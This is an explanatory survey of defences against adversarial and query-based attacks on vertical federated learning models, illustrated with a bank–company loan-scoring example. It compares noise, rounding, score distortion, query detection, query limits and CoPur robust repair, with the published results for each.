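Ordinary dropout removes important and unimportant units equally often. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that tends to keep the large outputs. It draws $n$ units at random from each layer, with replacement. Each draw picks unit $j$ with probability equal to its share of the layer's total absolute output, $p_j = |h_j|/\sum_k |h_k|$. Units that are never drawn are set to zero. A unit survives with probability $1-(1-p_j)^n$, and the method divides the surviving unit's output by that probability, which keeps its average output unchanged. The method needs no retraining, which would suit a bank that already has a trained model.

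On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 89.8 to 83.3 per cent. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255, the unprotected model's accuracy was 31.0 per cent and the pruned model's was 76.7 per cent.

Another result should have raised doubts. When Dhillon and colleagues calculated the attack on the unpruned model and applied it to the pruned one, accuracy fell to 50.8 per cent. This attack ignored the defence but did more damage than one that took it into account, which suggests that the second attack used poor gradients rather than that the model was robust. Dhillon and colleagues themselves noted that these gradients were noisier and took much more computation.

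Athalye and colleagues then averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and corrected a numerical fault that had made the gradients explode. With almost the same limit on pixel changes, accuracy fell to 9 per cent, and with twice the limit it fell to zero. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the random model ten times out of ten, accuracy at the larger limit stayed below 10 per cent.

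Dhillon and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary dropout applied in three ways: added to a finished model, used in both training and prediction, and used in training only. None of the three made the model more robust. The researchers suspect that training with dropout teaches every random part of the network to respond similarly, which would leave little variation to confuse an attacker.

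Recent work has not shown that random defences withstand adaptive attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) repeats that averaging can defeat them, and reports that BaRT, which applies random transformations to images, kept less than 10 per cent accuracy under adaptive attack on two of its test networks. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents a random defence, but limits its claims to attacks prepared on another model and calls defending against a fully adaptive attacker an open challenge.

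These adaptive attackers all averaged true gradients, and ten draws were enough. An attacker limited to queries has to make more queries for every draw, as the 134 pairs in the illustration show. Prediction-time dropout therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs, and whether that stops the attacker depends on how many the server allows.

### Dropping whole parties during training

Dropout can also remove a party's entire embedding. Sun, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties*, developed party-wise dropout for a different problem, in which a party stops taking part because of a network failure or the end of a contract. In their two-party experiment on CIFAR-10, the joint model was 74.53 per cent accurate. After the passive party left and the server replaced its embedding with zeros, accuracy fell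 to 51.24 per cent, below the 62.84 per cent that the active party achieved with its own model.

The active party had come to rely on its partner's data even for images it could have classified alone. To prevent this, party-wise dropout leaves out the passive party's embedding with probability $p$ in each round of training. With two parties, the average training loss becomes

$$(1-p)\,L(\text{both embeddings}) + p\,L(\text{active party's embedding only})$$

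so the top model also has to learn to predict from the active party's data alone. Sun and colleagues report that this raised accuracy after the passive party's departure by more than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10. They suggest choosing $p$ according to how likely each party is to leave.

Dropout should make the bank less dependent on the company when the company is absent, but it needn't reduce the company's influence when the company is present. In the toy loan model, the bank could train its own part of the score to be more accurate, but the top model would still add $1.2\,c_1 + 0.5\,c_2$ whenever the company sent an embedding, and a large enough $c_1$ would still turn a rejection into an approval. Stronger evidence from the bank might increase the margin that the company has to overcome. However, nothing in the training limits what the company can send, and the top model is trained only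 on genuine embeddings or zeros, never on hostile embeddings.

Party-wise dropout also does little against the poisoning phase. In Qiu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker altered 50 images for the last five rounds of training, so the top model received the planted vector 250 times. With $p = 0.3$, it would still receive the vector about 175 times, always with the target class. Sun and colleagues tested party-wise dropout with absent parties, not malicious ones, so its effect on ASR has not been measured.

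Designing a system to cope with absent parties can conflict with defending it against malicious ones. *Deep Latent Variable Model based Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) trained and tested models with some parties missing. As the number of parties rose from 4 to 12, several methods kept or improved their accuracy, because all the useful features were less likely to be missing at once. But Qiu and colleagues found that their attacks became more successful as honest parties joined, so a bank that adds suppliers to guard against failures may become easier to attack.

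*Mixture of Predefined Experts* (2026) addresses both problems with a gate that decides how much weight each of several sub-models gets in a prediction. In its experiments, the gate limited the influence of malicious or uninformative parties, and the system outperformed other VFL systems as more data went missing. If the gate reads the embeddings, though, an attacker's queries also measure the gate's response, and the attacker can search for an embedding that the gate weights heavily. A buyer should ask for a test in which the attacker optimises its embedding against the complete system, including the gate.

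## Random noise, coarser answers and query limits

Dropout at prediction time makes the answers noisy only as a side effect. A server can also add noise directly and choose how much to add and where. It can also round its answers, withhold the probabilities, or limit how many similar queries it answers. The main experiments on these defences tested attacks on image classifiers, not VFL models, so their figures are useful for comparing defences but don't predict the results a lender would get.

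### Fresh noise on every query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a model that adds new Gaussian noise (random numbers from a normal distribution) to every query before answering it. In VFL, the server would add the noise to the embeddings. Suppose the attacker sends its embedding $v$ and a copy shifted by a step $\mu$ in a random direction $u$. The server adds noise of size $\nu$ to both, and the attacker's estimate of the gradient becomes

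$$\hat g = \frac{\ell(v + \mu u + \nu z_1) - \ell(v + \nu z_2)}{\mu}\,u$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the server's random draws. If the loss is roughly linear near $v$, with true gradient $g$, the fraction is approximately

$$g \cdot u + \frac{\nu}{\mu}\; g \cdot (z_1 - z_2)$$

The attacker wants the first term, and the second is error. The error is typically $1.41\,\nu/\mu$ times as large as the first term, however steep the model is, so the protection depends on the ratio of the server's noise to the attacker's step. One pair of queries gives the wrong direction about 5 per cent of the time at a ratio of 0.1, 30 per cent at a ratio of 1, and 48 per cent at a ratio of 10, which is little better than guessing.

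Qin and colleagues proved a bound on how well an attack that follows this estimate converges. After $Q$ updates, the average squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{2L^{5/2}R^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\epsilon\,(Q+1)}}\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt 2}{2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values the attacker controls, $L$ limits the steepness of the loss, $R$ is how far the attacker may move, and $\epsilon$ is a small approximation error. It follows that the number of queries in the bound grows with the square of the bracket. A ratio of 1 multiplies it by 5.8 compared with no noise, and a ratio of 10 multiplies it by 229.

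The theorem is of limited use to a defender because it gives the most queries an attack should need, not the fewest. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) makes this criticism and adds that the theorem's smoothness assumptions are too restrictive in practice.

### How much noise a model can bear

Qin and colleagues tested noise on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They tuned each attack's step size and let it average repeated answers where that helped. The other two attacks in the table are Bandit and Square. Bandit estimates gradients as NES does, but also reuses its earlier estimates. Square changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that seem to help.

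| Defence | Accuracy (%) | ASR, NES (%) | ASR, Bandit (%) | ASR, Square (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.60 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.60 | 95.0 | 52.2 | 88.4 |
| Noise of 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 92.40 | 48.4 | 15.9 | 62.2 |
| Adversarial training | 89.48 | 19.3 | 37.7 | 50.1 |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.40 | 15.8 | 10.9 | 27.0 |

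Noise of 0.02 lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points and hardly affected two of the three attacks. After fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on noisy images, the model could tolerate more than twice the noise while losing only about one more percentage point of accuracy. A bank that wants to use noise should therefore train the top model with it.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) were more optimistic in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. Noise of only 0.01 lowered accuracy from 91.34 to 90.57 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.13 to 75.47 per cent on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it reduced the average success rate of six attacks after 20,000 queries from 87.9 to 10.0 per cent.

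Qin and colleagues object that such results overestimate the protection small noise gives, because they ignore attackers who take larger steps. In their own tests, NES with a step of 0.01 almost never failed against noise of 0.01. Byun and colleagues had considered larger steps, but argued that larger steps themselves worsen the gradient estimate. Qin and colleagues' ImageNet tests give this argument some support, since raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1 to 22.8 per cent.

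However, those image attackers could change each pixel by only 0.05 in total. A malicious party in VFL has no such limit unless the server imposes one, and a top model that takes a few dozen numbers as input may well be smoother than a deep image classifier. Larger steps are therefore probably a better option for the party than for the image attackers.

Small noise also interferes with attacks that use only the predicted label. These attacks send many queries close to the boundary between two classes, where a slight disturbance changes the answer. In Byun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, noise of 0.01 changed the label of about 25 per cent of the attackers' queries, compared with 2.1 per cent of ordinary images. At the second rate, about two in 100 of a lender's applicants would get a decision that depends on the random noise.

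### Noise inside the model

The server can also add the noise further on, to the hidden layers of the top model. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the chance of misleading the attacker then depends on

$$\frac{\nu}{\mu} \cdot \frac{\lVert\text{gradient with respect to the hidden layer}\rVert}{\lVert\text{gradient with respect to the input}\rVert}$$

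The second factor differs between layers, so a defender can look for a layer where noise disrupts the attack a lot for a given loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues compared input noise with hidden-layer noise on CIFAR-10 at the same accuracy, about 95 per cent. After 10,000 queries of the Square attack, a VGG19 network still classified 27.1 per cent of the images correctly with input noise and 58.4 per cent with hidden-layer noise. For a DeiT network, the figures were 67.6 and 67.9 per cent, so the advantage depends on the model.

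In VFL, adding noise to a hidden layer, like applying dropout there, disturbs information from both the bank and the company. The server can instead add noise only to the company's embedding.

### Averaging the noise away

The main objection to fresh noise, as to dropout at prediction time, is that an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

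The table continues the earlier example of the invented loan model. The true slope is 0.28, the noise in each probability is 0.01, and the step is 0.01. The last column assumes an embedding of 16 numbers.

| Pairs averaged | Typical error in the slope | Chance of the wrong direction | Queries for a full gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | 35% | 32 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 21% | 128 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 6% | 512 |
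| 64 | 0.09 | under 0.1% | 2,048 |

An attacker can improve accuracy by averaging over more queries or by using a larger step, which needs no extra queries. An attacker that kept its step at 0.01 would need 100 times as many queries to match the accuracy of a step of 0.1.

An attacker may not need to repeat queries on purpose. In Qiu and colleagues' generation attack, each number gets about 19 updates. If its slope stayed at 0.28, the 19 estimates would add up to 5.3, with a typical error of 3.1. The sum would have the right sign about 96 per cent of the time, although each estimate has the wrong sign a third of the time.

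The experiments disagree about whether deliberate averaging pays when the total number of queries is fixed:

- Nguyen and colleagues gave the Square attack 10,000 queries against VGG19. When it averaged ten answers at a time, the remaining accuracy fell from 27.1 to 3.2 per cent with input noise, and from 58.4 to 23.1 per cent with hidden noise.
- In Qin and colleagues' tests with 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers raised the ASR of the Square attack on CIFAR-10 from 69.9 to 87.9 per cent, but lowered that of NES on ImageNet from 23.8 to 21.9 per cent.
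- Byun and colleagues tested a label-only attack. With 10,000 queries, taking the most common of five answers lowered its ASR from 22.7 to 18.2 per cent. With 200,000 queries, taking the most common of 20 raised it from 31.0 to 46.6 per cent.

One likely reason is that NES already averages over its random directions and updates, so repeating queries mostly reduces the number of updates it can make. The Square attack accepts or rejects each change on a single comparison, so a chance draw of the noise can cause a wrong decision. With either attack, averaging works better when the attacker has more queries.

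Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging can't recover the true answer, because the average output of a curved function under noise differs from its output without noise. Their example is the sum of squares of $d$ numbers. Noise of size $\sigma$ raises its average by $d\sigma^2$, which is 15 for a large picture with 150,528 values and noise of 0.01. For an embedding of 16 numbers with the same noise, the increase is 0.0016. In this example, the shift is the same at every point, so it cancels when the attacker estimates the slope by subtracting one average from another.

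### Giving the same answer to the same query

If a server always adds the same noise for the same query, an attacker can't average the noise away by repeating that query. The server could store each answer and reuse it, or compute the noise from the query with a secret key.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same query. If the noise depends on the customer and the exact embedding, the company can change one number in the embedding by 0.0001 and get new noise. It can then average out the noise over many almost identical embeddings, much as before.

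If the noise depends only on the customer, small changes no longer produce new draws, but the noise stops hiding the slope. Suppose the server always adds 0.03 to one applicant's probability. The company sees 0.4057 and 0.4001 instead of 0.3757 and 0.3701, and the difference is still 0.0056. Fixed noise on the embedding is little better, because the company then measures the exact slope at a slightly different point.

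A compromise is to round the embedding before computing the noise, so that all embeddings in the same small cell get the same noise. The company must then move its embedding to another cell to get new noise. But an embedding of 16 numbers has many neighbouring cells, and the company can average over those as well.

Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about randomness in their own defence, which distorts the model's scores. A random version picks one of two distorted values for each answer. An attacker who knows this can repeat the query until both values appear and then follow the larger one. If the two values are equally likely, seeing both takes three queries on average, though Fu and colleagues give five. They therefore chose a version that always gives the same answer to the same input.

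### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing instead uses noise to prove that small changes to the input can't alter a prediction. The server makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the proof in 2019.

For two classes, let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that vote for the winner, and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. If the attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the cloud of copies moves with it. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to

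$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The winner keeps its majority as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With noise of 0.25 and 99 per cent of the votes, no change shorter than 0.58 can alter the prediction. As with randomised ablation, the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

The certificate is poorly suited to a malicious party, because that party can send anything. If the server clips each of the company's 16 numbers to between −1 and 1, the honest and manipulated embeddings can still be up to 8 apart. To certify that distance with 99 per cent of the votes, the server would need noise of 3.4, which would hide almost everything the company contributes. The certificate is better suited to Yao and colleagues' intruder, who keeps each change within a set range.

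Smoothing also needs much more noise than the defences above. Byun and colleagues use a noise level of 0.01, compared with at least 0.25 in certified defences. Qin and colleagues note that the vote requires many runs of the model for each answer and may help an attacker, because the averaged result gives a more accurate gradient estimate.

### Rounding the probabilities

Rounding hides small changes without adding randomness. For example, approval probabilities of 0.43 and 0.44 both come back as 0.4 when rounded to one decimal.

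Besides taking larger steps, the company can look for the point where the reported answer changes. In the invented loan model, its honest embedding gives a probability of 0.37, which the server reports as 0.4. The report changes to 0.5 once the true probability passes 0.45. This takes an increase of 0.27 in the company's first number or 0.64 in its second. The first number therefore has 2.4 times the effect, which matches the ratio of the weights, 1.2 and 0.5. Halving the search interval seven times locates each change to within 0.01, so an embedding of 16 numbers would take 112 queries instead of 32, still far below the 600 of the generation attack.

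Adding fresh noise before rounding can protect less than rounding alone. If the server adds noise of 0.05 and then rounds to one decimal, a true probability of 0.43 sometimes comes out as 0.5 and occasionally as 0.3. Averaged over many repeats, the answers come to about 0.43 for a true value of 0.43 and about 0.44 for 0.44, so an attacker can distinguish two values that rounding alone would always return as 0.4. A server that uses both should make the noise repeatable, so that the same query always gets the same answer.

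### Returning only the label

Returning only the class is the most extreme form of rounding. For a two-class model, the answer changes only when the prediction does. In the loan model, the company would see "reject" until it had raised its first number by 0.43, and then "approve". By then the search has already succeeded for that applicant, so the company needs the slopes only if it wants an embedding that works for other applicants too.

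*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) played down label-only attacks because they needed thousands of queries, compared with dozens for attacks that see the scores. That gap has narrowed. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested six attacks on undefended models. On CIFAR-10, the label-only attack SurFree needed 167 queries on average, and the score-based Square attack needed 390. On ImageNet, SurFree needed 645 and Square needed 346.

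Withholding the probabilities is still worthwhile if nobody needs them, because it doesn't reduce accuracy and it rules out the simplest attacks. But Ilyas and colleagues' figure of 2.7 million label-only queries came from an early attack on large pictures, so it isn't a good estimate of the number of queries needed to attack a bank's two-class model through 16 numbers.

### Answers shaped to mislead

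Chen and colleagues proposed a cleverer change to the scores, which leaves every predicted label as it was. Their defence works on the margin, the lead of the winning class over the runner-up in the model's raw scores. It cuts the range of margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the order within each one:

$$\text{reported margin} = 2\tau\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor + \tau - L$$

With $\tau = 6$, a true margin of 5 becomes 1 and a true margin of 4 becomes 2. An attacker who has lowered the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change.

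On CIFAR-10, the defended model kept 80.59 per cent accuracy after 2,500 queries of the Square attack, compared with 49.15 per cent for a model with random noise added to its inputs and 0.09 per cent for the undefended model. The defended model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94.8 per cent, whereas random noise lowered accuracy to 91.05 per cent.

An attacker who suspects the reversal can search in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues found that this weakened the defence, and offered a second version that replaces the linear reversal with a sine wave. Fu and colleagues then tried an attack that changes direction whenever it stops making progress. They also introduced a defence that divides each interval into narrow stripes. The reported margin moves with the true margin in one stripe and against it in the next, so neither search direction is reliable for long.

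The table gives their results for one ImageNet model, tested only on images that the undefended model classified correctly. The last column shows the lowest accuracy across four versions of the Square attack.

| Defence | No attack (%) | Ordinary attack (%) | Attack that reverses (%) | Worst of four (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Random noise of 0.02 | 95.8 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |
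| Reversed margins | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Sine wave | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Striped margins | 100 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 60.9 |

The striped defence performed best, but the 60.9 per cent may overstate how well it works. That figure comes from a version of the attack that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape from traps. This version was weak, leaving even the undefended model with 58.1 per cent, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against a stronger attack.

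Distorting the scores has two further weaknesses. It never changes the label, so it has no effect on label-only attacks. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this for Chen and colleagues' defence. Under one such attack, accuracy was 20.4 per cent with the defence and 20.5 per cent without it. The distortion also never exceeds $\tau$, so if a party can change the true margin by more than $2\tau$ in one step, even the distorted scores reveal which way the margin moved. The server would therefore also need to limit the size of embeddings.

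### What honest parties lose

Probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right. Chen and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random noise widened it from 3.52 to 6.32 per cent, while their defence narrowed it to 2.46 per cent because it adjusts the confidence as well as the margin.

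That improvement can't carry over to a two-class lender at the same settings. With ten classes, the defence can change the margin between the top two and adjust the other eight to correct the top class's probability. With only two, there are no others to adjust, so the margin determines the probability. A true margin of 0.1 is a probability of 0.525, and reversing it within an interval of 6 gives 5.9, a probability of 0.997. The lender would report borderline applicants as almost certain and almost certain ones as borderline. A much smaller interval would limit the damage but would also be easier for an attacker to step over.

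Rounding to two decimals changes a probability by at most 0.005, which few users would notice. But rounding to one decimal turns default risks of 1 and 4 per cent both into zero, although the expected losses on a loan of 10,000 are 100 and 400 if a default loses the whole sum.

A VFL server can avoid much of this loss by sending different answers to different parties. It can send the bank the exact posterior and the company a rounded or noisy copy. This does not reduce main-task accuracy, unlike adding noise to the embeddings, which changes the prediction itself. However, the model remains unprotected against an attacker who has found a good embedding by other means.

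The harm to the company depends on how it uses the posteriors. If it only checks its monthly payment, noise does little harm, since an error of 0.05 per customer shrinks to 0.0005 in the average over 10,000 customers. If it makes its own decisions about individual customers, the full error affects each decision. Rounding would also distort shares of credit that depend on small differences between posteriors, and rounding errors may not average out.

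### Detecting similar queries

A server can look for the attack in its record of past queries instead of degrading its answers. Estimating a gradient takes many similar queries, while ordinary users rarely send similar ones. *Blacklight*, a detector from 2022, rounds the pixels of each picture, computes short fingerprints (hashes) of many small windows, and raises an alarm when too many of them match those of an earlier picture. Another detector, PIHA, compares fingerprints designed to stay similar when pictures look alike.

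Such detectors catch ordinary attacks quickly, but the share of queries they flag varies widely between attacks. Li and colleagues found that *Blacklight* needed about five queries on average to detect an attack. It flagged 98 per cent of queries from the NES attack on ImageNet but only 3 per cent of those from the Boundary attack, which uses only labels.

Adaptive attacks succeed much more often. One of them, OARS, uses rejections to search for the smallest change that avoids an alarm. In Li and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 77.63 per cent of the time against *Blacklight* and 87.72 per cent against PIHA.

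Li and colleagues' own detector examines the whole sequence of queries, linking each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack forms a growing tree because the attacker tries many points around one position, then moves and tries again. The detector reduced the success of OARS to 4.08 per cent, with false alarms on 0.04 per cent of harmless queries. It needed about 20 queries to recognise an attack, so it missed the fastest ones. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive Square attack still succeeded 20 per cent of the time, because it needed fewer than ten queries for some pictures. The system also clears its records every 24 hours, which may let a patient attacker avoid detection.

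Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why similarity between queries is an unreliable sign of an attack. A detector that catches more attacks must also raise more false alarms, and the trade-off gets worse as the attacker spreads its queries out. In their simplest model, the detector raises an alarm when two queries round to the same values. For an embedding of 16 numbers, with rounding cells one unit wide and the original at the centre of its cell, random changes of typical size 0.1 to each number nearly always stay in the cell. At a size of 0.25, 47 per cent do, and at 0.5 only 0.2 per cent. Larger steps therefore help an attacker avoid detection as well as overcome noise and rounding.

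*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second signal to the similarity between queries. Each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, so the probabilities follow a pattern over time. Frames from a surveillance camera may look just as similar, but their probabilities shouldn't show that pattern. Checking for the pattern allowed a looser similarity test, and the detector found up to 100 per cent of attack sequences with at most 6 per cent false alarms. Other recent detectors found up to 97 per cent, with up to 42 per cent false alarms. Even a 6 per cent false alarm rate would be a heavy burden for a bank that had to suspend a supplier after every alarm.

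### Counting queries when each one names a customer

In VFL, the server can count exactly how often a company queries the same customer, even when encryption hides the embeddings, because every query carries a customer's ID and the company takes part under its own name. The operator of a public image service, by contrast, has to guess whether two pictures belong to the same attack, and an attacker can spread its queries over many accounts.

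An honest bottom model also gives the same output for the same records. If the company sends two different embeddings for one customer, its data or its model must have changed, and the bank can ask why. The server can also store the first embedding for each customer and answer every later request from that copy until the company announces an update. This would stop Yao and colleagues' attacker from querying one sample up to 2,000 times. Lost messages would cause no trouble, because a repeated request would get the stored answer.

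Limiting the company to one embedding per customer doesn't stop it from comparing different customers. It can raise a number in one rejected applicant's embedding and lower the same number in another's. The two applicants also differ in the bank's data, which adds noise to the comparison. If this makes their probabilities of approval typically vary by 0.1, then with a step of 0.01 and a slope of 0.28, the company would need about 640 pairs before the noise fell to the size of the signal. With a step of 0.5, a single pair gives the right direction about 97 per cent of the time. If the slope were a tenth as large, the 0.5 step would need about 26 pairs per number to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. For 16 numbers that is 832 customers, which a busy lender might supply within weeks.

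The company has to contribute to every loan decision, so capping its total queries at 200 would end the service after 200 applicants. The bank can instead cap the number of posteriors it sends back. If the company needs them only to check its payments, a random 1 per cent may be enough. With 10,000 applications a month, the company would see 100 posteriors and couldn't choose which. On Qiu and colleagues' bankruptcy data, 200 well-chosen queries made the attack almost certain to succeed, so even this cap would only delay an attack.

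Delaying answers also helps, because an attacker improves its embedding after each round of them. A bank that sends answers once a month allows only 12 rounds a year. Each monthly batch could still contain enough answers for a good gradient estimate, so delay works best together with a small sample.

If the server can read the embeddings, it can also check whether many different customers have almost the same one, which is the most visible trait of the generation attack. But honest data can produce the same pattern. An honest financial company may give every customer without shares or securities an identical embedding, just as a surveillance camera produces nearly identical frames. Embeddings that are very close but not identical are more suspicious.

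The server should make this comparison after any normalisation. Otherwise an attacker could shift or stretch its embeddings in ways that normalisation cancels, so that two queries testing the same point look unrelated in the server's records.

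## Repairing, screening and retraining against manipulated embeddings

A server that can read the embeddings can check whether they are consistent, because different records of the same customer tend to agree. A customer with a low income and no savings at the bank rarely owns a large portfolio of shares. If the company's embedding for that customer resembles a wealthy investor's, the server can replace it with a more plausible one (repair) or refuse to make a prediction (screening). The bank can also retrain the model on known attacks, or audit how the company computed its embedding.

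### Repair with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. An encoder $E$ might compress the 32 numbers from the bank and the company into eight, which a decoder $D$ expands back into 32. Eight numbers can't store everything, so the network learns the regularities of clean embeddings, such as a link between savings and shareholdings. Its outputs therefore tend to resemble clean embeddings even when its input does not. Researchers call this defence manifold projection because the possible outputs form a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space.

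Yao and colleagues compared projection on Fashion-MNIST with randomised smoothing, which took a majority vote over 100 noisy copies of the embeddings, and with dropout at a rate of 0.3 after every activation layer of the top model. All three lowered the attack success rate (ASR) when the intruder wanted a particular class and could change each number in the embedding by up to 30 per cent of the embedding's range. When the intruder only wanted a wrong answer and the limit was 10 per cent, smoothing and dropout made little difference. Projection cut the ASR by 35 to 72 per cent in that case, though some attacks still succeeded.

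The paper gives no main-task accuracy for any of the three defended models, so its comparison ranks the defences only by protection. Targeted attacks could have succeeded less often partly because a defended model had become worse at recognising the target class. The paper does give accuracy for a separate test on Real-sim, where adding another dropout layer increased the number of queries the attacker needed while accuracy stayed at 97 per cent.

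Projection can let a dishonest supplier move the repaired score to any value it likes by exaggerating enough. Suppose that three suppliers hold the same risk score for a customer and each sends it as a single number, so clean embeddings are always three equal numbers. The true score is 2, but one supplier sends 11, so the server receives (2, 2, 11). The nearest set of three equal numbers is (5, 5, 5), so the repaired score is 5. If the supplier sends 101 instead, the repaired score is 35.

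*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection in general form. Unless the manipulation is at right angles to the manifold, the error left after a linear projection grows in proportion to the manipulation. The example also shows that an attacker can still estimate gradients after projection. Raising the false number by 0.03 raises the repaired score by 0.01, and the attacker can measure that slope. A real autoencoder is more complicated than a linear projection, but it is still mostly smooth. Yao and colleagues' intruder had to keep its changes small, which may be one reason projection did so well in their test.

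### How CoPur separates true features from corruption

CoPur replaces projection with a search for the parties that don't fit with the rest. It was designed for sensors that all belong to one owner, but it notes that prediction in VFL works in much the same way. It assumes that only a few parties lie, but that those few may send anything.

The server receives the joined embeddings $h$ and treats them as a sum,

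$$h = l + e$$

where $l$ contains the embeddings that honest parties would have sent and $e$ is the corruption. Both have one block of numbers per party. An honest party's block in $e$ is zero, so most blocks of $e$ are zero, a pattern that mathematicians call block-sparse. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the system goes into use, the server trains an autoencoder on clean embeddings and trains the top model on the autoencoder's outputs.
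2. For each prediction, the server looks for embeddings $l$ that the autoencoder would reproduce unchanged, $D(E(l)) = l$, and that differ from the received ones in as few blocks as possible.
3. Counting blocks makes the search intractable for large problems, so the server minimises the total distance instead:

$$\min_l \sum_{i \in \Omega} \lVert h_i - l_i \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(E(l)) = l$$

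4. The server passes the solution through the autoencoder once more and gives the result to the top model.

Here $\Omega$ is the set of parties whose embeddings arrived, so the method also copes with parties that send nothing.

The distances in the sum are not squared, which limits the effect of one extreme value. In the example with three suppliers, the server chooses the score $z$ that minimises $|2-z| + |2-z| + |11-z|$. The total is 9 at $z = 2$, 10 at $z = 3$ and 12 at $z = 5$, so the server chooses 2, the true score. It would still choose 2 if the dishonest supplier sent 101. Squared distances would give 5 again, because their sum is smallest at the average, which one extreme value can shift, rather than at the median.

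A real autoencoder never reproduces its input perfectly, so the server allows a small total error $\delta$. It first searches the decoder's possible outputs using gradient descent, then improves the result by solving a relaxed version of the problem.

### When the recovery is exact

Take any two different sets of embeddings that the decoder could produce, and let $v$ be the difference between them, with $v_i$ the block for party $i$. Suppose that for every group $Q$ of $q$ parties,

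$$\sum_{i \notin Q} \lVert v_i \rVert > \sum_{i \in Q} \lVert v_i \rVert$$

The minimisation recovers the true embeddings, whatever up to $q$ dishonest parties send, if two conditions hold. The autoencoder must reproduce the true embeddings exactly, and any two plausible customers must differ more in the honest parties' data than in the dishonest parties' data.

The proof compares the true embeddings with a rival set that differs from them by $v$. An honest party sent its true block, so its distance is zero for the truth and $\lVert v_i \rVert$ for the rival. A dishonest party may have sent something close to the rival, but by the triangle inequality the rival's distance can be smaller than the truth's by at most $\lVert v_i \rVert$. Summed over all parties, the rival's distance exceeds the truth's by at least the left side of the condition minus the right side, which is positive, so the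 rival is not chosen.

The condition also explains why fewer than half of the observed parties may be corrupt. With four parties and $q = 2$, it would require parties 1 and 2 to differ more than parties 3 and 4, and also the reverse, which is impossible. Absent parties lower the limit. If two of ten parties fail to respond, at most three of the remaining eight may be corrupt.

If the autoencoder is imperfect, the left side must exceed the right by more than $2\delta$ whenever $v$ is longer than some length $\Delta$. The repaired embeddings then lie within $\Delta$ of those the autoencoder would have produced without an attack. If the server also adds randomised smoothing to the top model, and the smoothed model tolerates errors of size $\Delta$, this bound can give a guarantee about the prediction.

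A bank cannot assume that its own installation is certified, despite the word "certifiably" in the paper's title. Liu, Xie and colleagues leave to future work an algorithm for calculating how many corrupt parties a given autoencoder can tolerate. The theorem also applies to the optimal solution of the minimisation, and gradient descent through a neural network may stop at a worse one.

### Identical parties and unrelated parties

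If every party holds exactly the same information, all blocks of $v$ have the same length, and with $M$ parties the condition becomes $M - q > q$. Ten parties can therefore tolerate four corrupt ones. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* notes that when only one of the ten is corrupt, the honest parties account for 90 per cent of any difference between two plausible sets. Any share above 50 per cent is enough.

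Under these conditions, the company learns nothing from a query-based attack. The server returns the same posterior whatever number the company sends, so every slope the company estimates is zero. A larger step, which helped against rounding and noise, doesn't help here. But parties with identical data would have no reason to set up VFL.

If the bank's data and the company's data are unrelated, every honest company embedding is plausible next to every bank embedding, so two plausible sets can differ in the company's block alone. The bank's block of $v$ is then zero. The condition would require zero to exceed a positive number, so the guarantee no longer holds. The company can carry out Qiu and colleagues' replay attack by sending the embedding of a customer whom the model approved. The joined set looks genuine, so the minimisation finds a total distance of zero and CoPur passes the false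 embedding on unchanged.

The theorem never covers a dishonest party in a two-party system, even when the data overlap completely, because one of two parties is already half. If one supplier sends 2 and the other sends 11, every score between 2 and 11 has the same total distance of 9 from the two values. A bank that runs the server knows that its own embedding has not been manipulated, so it could hold it fixed during the search. The company would then be limited to embeddings that are plausible for this customer.

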